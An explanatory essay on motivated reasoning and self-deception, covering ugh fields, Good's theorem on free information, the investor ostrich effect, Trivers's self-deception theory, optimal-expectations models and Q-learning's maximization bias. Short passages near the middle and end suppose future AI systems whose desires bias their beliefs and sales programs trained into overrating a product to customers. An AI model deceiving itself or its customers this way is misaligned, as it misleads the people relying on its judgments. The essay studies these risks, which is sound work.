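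In Byrnes's example, a man wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't make himself believe it by willpower, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His world model then learns from the stories as it should, but his choice of reading was biased, so he ends up sincerely believing what he wanted to believe.

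Scott Alexander described the same problem earlier in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who sees a yellowish blob in the corner of their eye has to turn their head to find out whether it's a lion. Turning is an action taken to gain knowledge, and it may reveal something unpleasant. Most people would turn anyway, but people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes dread opening their budgeting program, and their finances get worse.

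Alexander speculated that the brain handles a task as new as taxes partly in regions that reward can train. If reward trained all of this thinking, people could convince themselves that their taxes were done, and even a letter from the tax office would not change their minds. If reward trained only 5% of it, people could still learn not to check. In Byrnes's account, they could learn this even if reward had no direct influence on the belief, as long as opening the tax program is an action that reward can train.

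### How a thought becomes painful

Alexander calls the tax problem an "ugh field", a term he borrowed from another forum writer, Roko Mijic, for a subject that a person flinches from before consciously thinking about it. Mijic thinks the flinch develops because prediction errors carry pain backward from a punishment to its earliest warning, just as they carry credit backward from food. Suppose an agent thinks of an official letter, opens it, and reads bad news worth −20. All its estimates start at 0, its learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

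| Letter | Error on thinking of it | Error on opening it | Error on reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| 4 | −10 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

By the fourth letter, half of the pain comes when the agent thinks of the letter. When it thinks of a fifth letter, the prediction error is −13.75. If it then drops the thought, the error is +13.75, and this relief reinforces turning away from the thought.

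A daydream about Swahili eventually loses its appeal because the agent has it repeatedly and gets no reward. An ugh field isn't corrected this way. The agent has stopped opening letters, so its estimated value for opening one stays at −18.75, even if the next envelope contains a tax refund.

Avoiding the bill probably loses reward in the long run, since paying it would bring lasting relief. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, Anna Salamon gives another reason why the agent keeps avoiding it. She guesses that hyperbolic discounting is only a small part of the explanation, and that the larger part is that simple learning systems improve by small steps and can't find a path from not thinking about the bill to relaxing after paying it. A person who plans can find that path, and imagining the relief may make the first step easier.

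Salamon's other examples are harder to spot because the person stays busy. People play games against opponents they usually beat and ask for criticism from those likely to praise them. They go through the motions of studying, feel good about their diligence, and pay little attention to whether they are learning.

### Where the excuses come from

Avoidance explains why some thoughts are missing, but people also produce excuses, often ingenious ones. Byrnes explains these by how people search for ideas. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut will be open" in mind and looks for a plausible way to get there. That pleasant ending makes every thought in the search more pleasant, so the person keeps going. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep "and then the widget will fail" in mind. That thought is unpleasant, so they give up at the slightest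 excuse. This is why companies give the job of finding flaws to a red team, a separate group whose members want the plan to fail.

On this account, a person's reasoning follows what they want, which may not be to succeed. For example, a small child told to do something without help may dramatically act as if they can't do it.

John Wentworth's *Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes that motivated reasoning comes from a conflict between two planners. In his example, he has been playing the strategy game Civilization all evening. At 10 pm he knows he should go to bed, but he tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter much. Wentworth attributes these excuses to an old, short-range planner that tries out whatever might keep the good feeling going. In humans, its outputs have to get past a newer, long-range planner that takes account of tomorrow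 and other people's opinions, and "half an hour won't matter" happens to succeed. Wentworth thinks the long-range planner evolved too recently for the two to have developed a way of cooperating.

Seth Herd, replying to Wentworth, mostly agrees with Byrnes but puts more weight on missing feedback. In his account, the brain chooses thoughts with a system that originally chose movements, and it uses all its intelligence to guess how much reward each thought will lead to. People seldom get feedback that corrects these guesses. A respected friend may say that an idea is stupid, or a person may trace a bad result back to the belief responsible, if the belief's appeal doesn't stop them first. Without such feedback the guess goes uncorrected, so Herd expects the most bias on questions that are hard to settle, such as ethics and politics.

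All three accounts can explain the Civilization player. They disagree about other cases:

| | Byrnes | Wentworth | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps a biased thought going | It feels good to think | It gets past the long-range planner | A guess about its reward that nothing has corrected |
| Where bias should be worst | Where a mistake has no quick personal cost | Where an excuse buys pleasure now | Where feedback is rare |
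| Other animals | Any that plan this way | Few or none | No clear prediction |

The evidence on animals doesn't help yet, because it's unclear how anyone could tell whether a mouse was making excuses, a problem Byrnes raised with Wentworth. A commenter gave a more useful example, pointing out that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket, although the mistake seems to bring no short-term benefit unless the belief itself is one. Byrnes's account allows the belief to be a benefit, since it is pleasant to imagine winning. Herd's account can explain why the mistake lasts, since a losing ticket is little evidence against it when nearly all tickets would lose even in a generous lottery.

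The accounts also differ in how well they explain self-deception when feedback is quick. Byrnes observes that people rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, but they often deceive themselves about politics. This also fits Herd's account. But the Civilization player is tired within hours, has probably been tired many times before, and still finds the excuse convincing. Wentworth's account best explains this. He adds that a person who learns to spot the usual excuses may find a better one, such as an argument that motivated reasoning is good in the long run.

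Byrnes's account covers the most cases with the fewest assumptions, and it doesn't depend on a guess about human evolution. But Wentworth's observation that an excuse has to convince some part of the person that cares about the future would strengthen it. As another commenter said, the two accounts are mostly compatible.

### When looking is free

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who chooses rationally, so an ideal decision maker gains no expected utility by avoiding it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

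Let u(a, h) be the utility of action a if hypothesis h is true, and let e stand for the possible results of looking. The agent can expect:

Without looking: the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(h) u(a, h)

After looking: Σ P(e) × [the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(h | e) u(a, h)]

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because whatever the agent sees, it can still take the action it would have taken without looking. It does better on average if something it might see would change its choice. With the yellow blob, the best choice without looking was to flee, which loses 5. An agent that turns its head first flees only from the one blob in ten that is a lion, so it loses 0.5 on average.

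Good also applied the theorem to memory. Consulting evidence an agent already has is another observation, so an ideal agent has no reason to avoid recalling an unwelcome memory if doing so takes no time or effort.

Real agents fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that "free" rules out anything the agent counts as a cost, including dread. According to Wheeler, Bayesians (who treat beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence) commonly assume that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of this kind. Some exceptions, however, don't seem to involve one.

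The theorem assumes, for example, that the agent will use the information as it would now want to. Alexander describes visiting friends who sometimes leave brownies on their kitchen counter. He was on a diet and knew that he would eat any he saw. As he walked past, he compromised by glancing at the edge of the counter while keeping the most likely spot for brownies out of view. Not looking at all would have been sensible, because he didn't trust himself to use the information as he wanted to.

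The guarantee also requires that looking not change the facts. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that refusing to look at a lion won't stop it, but refusing to meet a neighbor's eye may prevent a lecture. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games for a similar reason.

The theorem also requires the agent to interpret what it sees correctly. An agent that expects to misread the letter, or to forget half of it, has no guarantee of gaining by opening it. Ahmed and Salow argue that this guarantee can fail even for an agent without such faults. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one place on either side. Two tickets are for sale at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd and the other pays a dollar if it is even, so neither is worth buying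 before a glance. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even, so the person buys the even ticket and loses. The same happens at every position, so anyone who knows this in advance should refuse to look. Whether a glance works this way is debatable, since a person who put most of their confidence in the middle position would buy the right ticket.

Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't hold for agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Information can further harm learners by drawing them toward quick rewards. Estes's students did better when they saw the reward they would have got from the response they rejected. But Otto and Love's *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010) found that this kind of information severely hindered people when the choice with the best immediate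 reward was worse in the long run.

### The unopened bill

Of these failures, dread matters most for self-deception. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a pile of letters contains an unpaid bill. Leaving it there leads to a fine of 100, and finding it brings dread worth 20. The bill itself costs the same either way. On average:

Cost of checking now: 0.3 × 20 = 6

Saving later: 0.3 × 100 = 30

If the person gives the later saving a weight of w, avoidance is worthwhile only if 6 is greater than 30w, so w must be below one fifth. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, the fine would have to be at least 16 weeks away.

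The threshold for w depends on when the dread comes and whether it grows. If the fine would bring the same dread when it arrived, checking only moves the dread forward, and avoidance is the better choice only when w is below one sixth. But dread can also grow, because a person who has ignored a bill for months also feels bad about the delay, so each delay can make the next more attractive. If the dread reaches 60, checking brings 18 of dread on average, and avoidance is the better choice whenever w is below three fifths.

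In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Fox, the commenter who defended accurate perception against Alexander, applied this reasoning to tax letters. Fox suspected that people's learning works properly and that their reward is at fault, because opening the letter hurts more than it is worth to them. That may be true of someone with a w of 0.1. For someone with a w of 0.5, checking is worth 15 − 6 = 9, so avoiding it is a mistake even by their own standards. An ugh field could cause that mistake by keeping the person from testing and correcting their estimate.

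### Investors who would rather not know

Researchers have measured avoidance most precisely in investors, whose accounts record every login. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) reports that logins to 100,000 American retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008 were 9.5% lower after days when the stock market fell. The researchers call this the ostrich effect. The median investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on only one, so most logins can't have led directly to a trade.

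Investors who held only bonds did the opposite and checked their accounts more when stocks were down. This suggests that feelings matter, since a falling stock market wasn't bad news about their own holdings. But after falls of more than about 3% in a day, investors' desire for information outweighed their desire to avoid bad news. Many logged in during the crash of late 2008, although they must have expected losses.

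If people log in less often after bad results, that doesn't prove that feelings caused the change. In the mathematical model of *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025), an agent with no feelings about information can behave the same way, because checking takes effort and is more useful in some conditions than in others.

*Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) found the effect again in about 97,000 British accounts, with evidence that is harder to explain without appealing to investors' feelings. In the days after buying a stock, investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the stock had risen the day before, an increase of about 8%. The difference remained after adjusting for movements in the whole market. Among investors who logged in on a Saturday, those whose stock had gained on Friday were also more likely to return on Sunday,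 when the markets were closed and there was nothing new to see.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues followed this with three preregistered experiments. In one, they emailed investors the recent performance of a stock they owned, then offered them money to answer questions about it. Those whose stock had gained were 20.8% more likely to take part. In another, doubling the payment affected participation less than whether the stock had gained or lost. In the last, they promised some participants new information about the stock, but the promise had little effect.

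These investors had already read the news and were avoiding having to think about it. Good's theorem barely applies, since they had the information, but we would expect this behavior if attention is an action that reward can train.

It's less clear that the avoidance does much harm. Unlike someone with an unopened bill, a long-term saver who won't trade saves nothing by looking, so even slight dread is enough to make avoidance worthwhile. According to the Rotman School of Management, the psychologist Matthew Hilchey expects the ostrich effect mainly where information is useless. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that avoidance may even help investors by keeping them from selling in a panic. The Icelandic research that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite is closer to the case of the bill, since it found that users of a personal finance app could have avoided substantial penalties by checking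 their accounts more often.

### Making it pay to check

One remedy that may have evolved is involuntary attention. A person with a very itchy arm keeps thinking about it even though every thought is unpleasant. Byrnes thinks that the itch controls attention without going through the main reward system, and that anxiety works similarly. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a related trick, in which "there might be a lion" is scarier than "there is a lion," so that looking brings relief. If worrying about the bill carries a penalty of 1 a day until the person checks, six days of worry are as bad as checking.

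But anxiety doesn't make people think well. Byrnes describes a parent who stares out of the window after their child misses a curfew, and imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. The parent can't stop thinking about the danger but learns nothing new about it.

Small immediate rewards can also help. *Defeating Ugh Fields In Practice* describes evidence that a chance of winning $10 to $100 greatly improves how reliably people take life-saving medicine. An immediate reward of more than 6 would be enough to get someone to deal with the bill, even if they gave the fine no weight. But someone else has to know about the task and confirm that the person did it.

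Rewarding accurate forecasts is more general, because it works for any question that gets settled. Under the squared-error rule from the lion forecasts, someone who says there is a 30% chance of a bill expects a score of −0.21. Checking first raises this to 0. To outweigh an average dread of 6, each point of score would have to be worth about 29. The forecaster must also be required to answer, because if declining the question scores 0, a person can get the best possible score without looking. And many political and moral questions never get settled, so nobody can score forecasts about them.

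The remaining remedy is to change how it feels to be wrong. Byrnes recommends making errors less threatening, for instance by not treating an opinion as part of one's identity, taking pride in looking for flaws, and spending time with people who admire that habit. In the case of the bill, deciding in advance how to pay it might reduce the dread of checking it from 20 to 10. Herd thinks that learning to love being wrong is effective but difficult, and that taking pride in one's rationality gives some resistance to motivated reasoning but not immunity. Someone who enjoys feeling open-minded, rather than finding flaws, may learn to admit small mistakes and leave the large ones alone, like the student who enjoys feeling diligent.

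Byrnes expects future AI systems to need similar habits. If an AI can use its full intelligence to decide what to learn and think about, its desires can influence its beliefs the way a person's do. If it can't, he doubts that it could do original science at a human level. He put GPT-4 among the AIs that can't, but reinforcement learning has since trained reasoning models such as o3 to work through problems in long chains of thought, which give them far more choice about what to consider next. Byrnes thinks that a sufficiently capable AI would notice that accurate beliefs are useful and teach itself to look for its own mistakes. But it would have this reason to look for mistakes only in beliefs whose accuracy helped it get what it wanted.

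## Can a false belief be worth having?

Some biologists and economists argue that certain false beliefs help the people who hold them. The oldest version of this argument is about lying.

### Fooling oneself to fool others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers thought that self-deception would be nearly useless to an animal that lived alone, since it has to deal with the world as it is. But believing a lie can help someone tell it, because a liar who knows he is lying may give himself away through his eyes, voice or sweating palms. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers proposed that people tend to keep true information in the unconscious mind and false information in the conscious mind, which others see first.

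His own example was petty theft. For at least forty years he had pocketed other people's pens and lighters without noticing, and he once took a school principal's keys from the desk between them. Because he never noticed, he could sincerely deny any bad intention. The habit also caused him trouble, since he pocketed his own chalk and then had none to lecture with.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argued in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people who believe their own lies avoid the mental effort of lying and may be punished less if others discover the truth. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than their abilities justify, which brings social advantages.

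Scott Alexander's *Trivers on Self-Deception* connects Trivers's theory of self-deception to reinforcement. Reward may select one set of actions and a different set of thoughts, so a person can give to charity to impress others and think, "I did that because I'm a nice person". A commenter described using a bug to win an online game and being sincerely outraged when the administrators called it cheating. The commenter later reread the team's private messages and found one in which they had told everyone not to mention the bug to the administrators.

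Stories like this can't show that the audience is the reason for the self-deception. According to the blog post *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had tested whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. After a difficult mental task, they told half of their subjects that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These subjects privately rated their performance higher than the control group did. The researchers also gave people partly random feedback, which made some more confident by chance, and greater confidence made people more persuasive face to face.

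Soldà and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, found the same two effects. They also found that people who expected to persuade others searched for information in ways that brought them more flattering feedback, much like the man who reads only about violent socialists.

These results support the claim about confidence better than the claim about hiding lies. None of them shows that the subjects also kept an accurate estimate in mind. The commentary *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011) objected that most research finds people to be poor lie detectors, in which case a liar gains little by believing the lie. Believing it may not remove the signs of lying either. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) speculates that people who were unsure how well they had done may have partly convinced themselves that they had done well. Their skin responses and behavior still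 resembled those of liars.

*Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) argued that evolution should also have favored audiences that resist false confidence. The experiments show that confidence still works in a short meeting with a stranger, but it might not in a small group whose members know one another for life. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

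### When nobody is listening

John Wentworth thinks the social theory explains only some motivated reasoning. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, he gives one example that fits the theory well. He stays in an interesting conversation for two hours after he promised to pick up his partner, and he will find it easier to convince her that this was justified if he can convince himself. But the Civilization player who tells himself that half an hour won't matter has nobody to persuade. In other cases there is someone to persuade, but the reasoning makes things worse, because people often invent a defense when an apology would plainly have served them better.

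A commenter suggested that getting others to accept an obvious lie can display status, which might explain why people sometimes don't apologize, but it doesn't explain the Civilization player. One could say he is rehearsing for an imaginary audience, but Wentworth points out that nobody would have predicted his behavior from the social theory.

Wentworth concludes that motivated reasoning is simply harmful, a side effect of the recent evolution of long-range planning. He answers the objection that evolution should have removed it by saying that human brains have been changing quickly and still have many faults. Finding the same kind of reasoning in many other mammals would count against his explanation, because evolution would have had much longer to remove it.

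Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, took the opposite view, that self-deception could have evolved for its direct benefits to the individual. The benefit usually suggested is that optimism motivates people to try. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), argues that this explanation fails. He imagines a venture that is worth attempting and has a 35% chance of success. A person who acts only when the chance seems to be above 50% will attempt it if deluded into seeing a 70% chance, but a person who acts whenever the chance is above 30% will attempt it without any delusion.

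Pinker prefers the second design because a mind uses the same belief for many decisions. Someone who always dresses too warmly would do better to change their rule for when to wear a sweater than to reset the thermometer to read five degrees too high. The reset thermometer would read 35°F when the temperature was 30°F, and they would leave their plants outside to freeze.

This is also the argument for training an agent's vision separately from its choices, and it is convincing if the designer can change any part of the agent. It leaves two ways a false belief can benefit an agent without an audience. The belief may be pleasant in itself, or the agent may be stuck with a bad decision rule. Economists have analyzed both cases.

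### The pleasure of hope

People enjoy looking forward to good things. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker count this pleasure as part of a person's well-being, along with the pleasure of the events themselves. False hope therefore adds to well-being by making the wait enjoyable, but it also reduces well-being by leading to worse decisions. The optimal beliefs are those that give the highest average well-being over the person's life.

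Suppose a shopkeeper has a chance p of winning a contract worth 1. If she overestimates the chance by e, she enjoys the wait more by e. But she must order stock before she hears the result. The best order is p units, she orders p + e, and the mistake costs her 5e². Her net gain from the bias is

gain = e − 5e²

| Bias (e) | Extra pleasure | Cost of the wrong order | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |
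| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

A little optimism does almost no harm because decisions close to the best one are nearly as good. At a bias of 0.01, the pleasure is twenty times the loss from worse decisions. As the bias e increases, the loss grows at a rate of 10e and the pleasure at a rate of 1, so the best bias is 0.1 and the net gain is 0.05. If mistakes were ten times as harmful, the best bias would be only 0.01. This agrees with evidence Brunnermeier and Parker cite that weather forecasters and people who publish betting odds make very accurate predictions.

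The result depends on the person being able to adjust their choice by small amounts. The animal that sees a yellow blob can only flee or stay, and it should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 5%. If the true chance is 10%, believing that it is 6% does no harm because the animal still flees, but if the animal believes that it is 4%, it stays and its average loss doubles from 5 to 10.

The best bias may also be very large. In *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations*, an agent that can believe whatever it likes about its luck will believe that it needn't make any effort. Suppose an agent is 2 units short of a target, and effort and luck can both close the gap. Luck averages 0, with a variance of 1. The agent loses the square of the remaining gap plus the square of its effort. An accurate agent makes 1 unit of effort, expects to lose 3, and loses 3 on average. A deluded agent,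 certain that luck will supply both units, makes no effort. It expects to lose nothing and loses 5 on average. If the expected loss counts as much as the actual loss, the deluded agent's average loss is 2.5, so it is better off than the accurate agent, whose average is 3.

This is the learner that imagines success and does nothing, and here imagining success is its best policy. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest adding a penalty to their model for beliefs that are far from the truth. The model already rules out belief in the impossible. A woman without a lottery ticket can't believe that she will win, so she has to buy a ticket before she can dream about winning, even though tickets lose money on average. Governments have profited from this wish. In the 1870s, Russia financed most of its national debt with bonds that paid out like a lottery.

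Wishful thinking can make people pessimistic. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors can bet on or against a risky asset. They end up with 78% too optimistic about the asset, 22% too pessimistic, and none holding an accurate belief. The pessimists have bet that the asset will fall, so they find it pleasant to expect a fall.

### Confidence against procrastination

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), are mainly interested in a benefit that doesn't depend on enjoying the belief. They consider a person who is tempted to put off work. Ability, θ (theta), is the chance that a project will succeed. Success is worth V, and the effort costs c. Ignoring ordinary discounting, the person decides as follows:

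Planning in advance: work if θ is above c/V

When the time comes: work if θ is above c/(βV)

Here β (beta) is below 1, because the effort is now immediate and the reward is still in the future. Suppose V is 10, c is 3 and β is 0.5. A student then plans to work if he believes his ability is above 0.3, but does the work only if he believes it is above 0.6. If he knows that his ability is 0.5, he will plan to work and then not do it. If he wrongly believes that it is 0.7, he will work and gain an average of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, by the standards he had when he made the plan. But if his true ability is 0.2, the same belief makes him work for an average loss of 1.

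Pinker would tell the student to change his decision rule. The student would like to, but he can't change β. He can influence what he will later believe, so he has a reason to avoid accurate information, like the dieter who avoids looking at the brownies. Pinker's objection still applies to evolution, which could presumably have made people more patient.

The student can't simply decide to believe that he is able. Bénabou and Tirole suppose that he manages his memory, by dwelling on praise, avoiding reminders of failure, and finding reasons to distrust his critics. But he knows that he does this, so he also discounts his happy memories. Suppose that his ability is equally likely to be high or low, and that he gets bad news only when it is low. If he always forgets bad news, having none in mind tells him nothing, and he has to assume that he is average:

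| High ability | Low ability | Confidence if he forgets all bad news | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | He always works |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | He never works |

In the first case, forgetting helps the student, because he works when his ability is 0.5 and gains 2. In the second, it hurts him, because he no longer trusts good news and gives up even when his ability is 0.9, where an honest student would have worked. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down every fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

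They doubt that evolution simply made everyone optimistic. Overconfidence varies from task to task, many people underrate themselves, and people often work hard to defend their self-image, which they wouldn't need to do if optimism were automatic.

### Sending signals to oneself

People also learn about themselves from what they do. In *Willpower and personal rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) assume that people forget their past motives and infer them from their past actions. Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec built a model of self-deception on a similar idea. *Protesting too much*, their commentary with Ryan McKay on von Hippel and Trivers, describes the model. One part of the mind produces statements and actions, another part interprets them, and the two can share information only through the person's behavior.

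Suppose a man tells himself every morning that his marriage is happy. If the part of him that interprets his words believes them, he feels better and the self-deception has worked. If that part expects him to say so whether or not it's true, the words don't reassure him, but silence would still seem like an admission that the marriage is unhappy. If saying the words lowers his utility by 1 and the loss of self-esteem from silence would lower it by 5, he will keep saying them without ever being convinced. This could explain why people sometimes insist on things they don't seem to believe, which a theory of successful self-deception can't explain.

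Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model in 2010 by having people sort items into categories and giving them a financial reason to deceive themselves. People reliably made self-deceptive judgments, which varied with the incentive. Their confidence was highest at moderate levels of self-deception, as one would expect if the interpreting part stops believing signals that are too convenient. The cold-water experiment also fits the model, since keeping an arm in the water can't improve a person's heart but can seem like evidence that it is healthy.

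McKay and colleagues think that von Hippel and Trivers overlook guilt. If lying convincingly were all that mattered, evolution should have made everyone a psychopath, who can lie without needing to believe the lie. They suggest that people deceive themselves because they want to see themselves as moral, and that deceiving others without guilt is a by-product. Both explanations can be true, because a person who feels no guilt may also lie more convincingly.

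### Belief as a bet

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is improbable, because the reward for believing would be infinite if he exists. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that people unconsciously treat ordinary beliefs in this way. In his model, the brain first estimates the probability of each hypothesis from the evidence. It then calculates what each belief would be worth:

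value of believing A = Σ P(H | evidence) × V(A, H)

V(A, H) is the value of believing A when H is true. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value, with a confidence equal to the difference between that value and the next highest. Suppose the evidence gives climate change a probability of 20%, and believing in it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not. The expected value of believing in it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If the expected value of believing that climate change is a hoax is only 2, the person believes in climate change with a confidence of 1.6, although the evidence is against it.

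Wanting something to be true makes no difference in this model; what matters is how much the person would lose by being wrong in each direction. If the person would gain 5 from climate change being a hoax, they would gain it whatever they believed, so both beliefs rise in value by 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the gap between them stays at 1.6. Rigoli therefore expects no general bias toward optimism, and reviews of the experiments have found mixed evidence for one.

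His best evidence is a 2009 experiment by Adam Harris and colleagues. People read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are deadly, and they estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates when the father could respond to the estimate by building a fence than when nothing could be done. This fits the model, but it isn't clear that anyone's belief changed. If a high number might save a child, people have a reason to give one whether or not they believe it. Giving a high number for that reason would be a change of decision rule in Pinker's sense.

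Rigoli's model predicts wishful thinking when a belief is itself rewarding, but not when the person merely wants an outcome. This difference in the source of the pleasure explains the apparent contradiction with Brunnermeier and Parker. If believing in the hoax is comforting in itself, the comfort raises the value of that belief alone. A comfort worth 2 would raise it from 2 to 4, above the other belief's 3.6, and the person would switch. Rigoli adds bonuses of this kind to explain why people dislike changing their minds.

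The model has so many adjustable values that it can fit almost any belief after the fact, as Rigoli partly concedes. He also has to cap the values, because otherwise a large enough reward would make people believe anything.

### Who selects the belief?

Rigoli thinks that the brain weighs costs and benefits each time it forms a belief. In error management theory, developed by the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss, people instead inherit useful biases without calculating anything, because ancestors who had those biases had more children. Rigoli argues that an inherited bias should be rigid, while a calculated one should change with the situation. The persuasion experiments support a flexible bias, since people became more confident when they learned that confidence could earn them money. However, evolution may have produced that flexibility.

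Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that biases people's beliefs as hard-wired and assume people don't know about it. The shopkeeper might not keep her bias if she learned from experience. Suppose she bids for many contracts and updates her estimate as the animal did with lions, moving it a tenth of the way toward each result. On average, an initial bias of 0.1 would shrink to 0.035 after ten contracts and 0.012 after twenty. Her pleasure isn't part of this learning rule, so it can't slow the correction. If reward adjusted her beliefs directly, as it adjusted Ned's, it could hold the bias near 0.1.

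Experiments suggest that people correct such beliefs when the feedback is clear. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), 36 people took a test with access to the answers, then predicted their scores on three further tests without answers. Their predictions were too high by 0.73 standard deviations on the first of these, 0.35 on the second and 0.20 on the third, and the last gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, also found that people who had seen answer hints expected higher scores on the next test, although they did no better on it than others.

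Evolution can therefore maintain a useful bias only if learning doesn't remove it. People might learn more from good news than from bad, or the bias might be confined to questions that experience seldom settles. Trivers cites a survey in which 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession, and unlike the people who took the tests, they never get a score that would prove them wrong.

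Evolution also doesn't select for happiness. The shopkeeper's pleasure matters only if it leads to more surviving children. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that happiness is linked to better health, that many environments reward people who take risks, and that beliefs which respond to how harmful a mistake would be are harder to exploit than fixed biases. These points could explain why hope might have evolved, but they don't show that it helped survival more than it harmed it. Trivers's theory has less difficulty here, because persuading others brings benefits such as status and allies, whether or not the belief is pleasant.

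A designer can select for false beliefs without intending to. Suppose a company trains many sales programs and copies the ones that sell the most. If customers trust confident sellers, the company will end up with programs that overrate the product. A program that kept learning from returned goods could correct its estimate, but one that stopped learning before the first return would keep the bias.

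## Why do learned values tend to be too optimistic?

A learner can become too optimistic by accident when it picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, since an estimate may be the highest only because it is too high. This optimism is a statistical effect that appears even in a program that gains nothing from it, and more experience usually reduces it. A learner also becomes too optimistic if it gives better-than-expected results more weight than worse-than-expected ones, and more experience does not correct this bias.

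### The highest of ten estimates

Suppose an agent can pull ten levers that all pay 0 on average, though single payments vary. After a few pulls of each, it has ten estimates, each wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 on average. With a hundred levers, the highest would be about 2.5. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction has probably overestimated what the object was worth.

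*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that estimation errors from any source, not just luck, can make learned values too optimistic. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates add up to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. With ten levers and a C of 1, the highest estimate is too high by at least a third of a point.

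This maximization bias matters most in Q-learning, a model-free method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the value of the action it took toward a target:

target = r + γ × [the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′]

The agent uses the highest value because the update assumes it will take the best action next. If the ten levers are in a room and γ is 0.9, the value of opening the door moves toward 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39, even though nothing in the room has any value. The value of the step before the door then moves toward 1.25. The error shrinks with each step back, but each earlier state with several uncertain options adds a new error. If every state had ten options with the same noise, the excess x would settle at about 13.9, the solution to x = 0.9(x + 1.54).

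Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) demonstrates the effect with roulette. A program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table and receive nothing. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best choice is to leave. After updating its value for every action 100,000 times, the program valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Each bet leads back to the table, so its target includes the highest estimate among all the bets. A lucky win on one number therefore raises the value of the rest. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the values to about $9.60, still high enough for the program to keep betting.

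In theory, Q-learning with a table of values learns the correct values if it has unlimited experience. Worse-than-expected results lower estimates that are too high. But when one estimate falls, the learning target uses whichever estimate is now the highest, and that one may also be too high.

### Choosing with one estimate and judging with another

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two tables of values, A and B, and to update only one of them after each experience, picked at random. When it is A's turn, the target is

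target for A = r + γB(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest value in A

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of learned values, A and B. To update A, it chooses the action with the highest value in A but uses that action's value from B. This is like choosing an investment fund by last year's returns and judging it by this year's. When it updates B, the tables swap roles. In the example with ten levers, the lever with the highest value in A averages 1.5 in A but 0 in B, because B learned from different pulls. In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning did.

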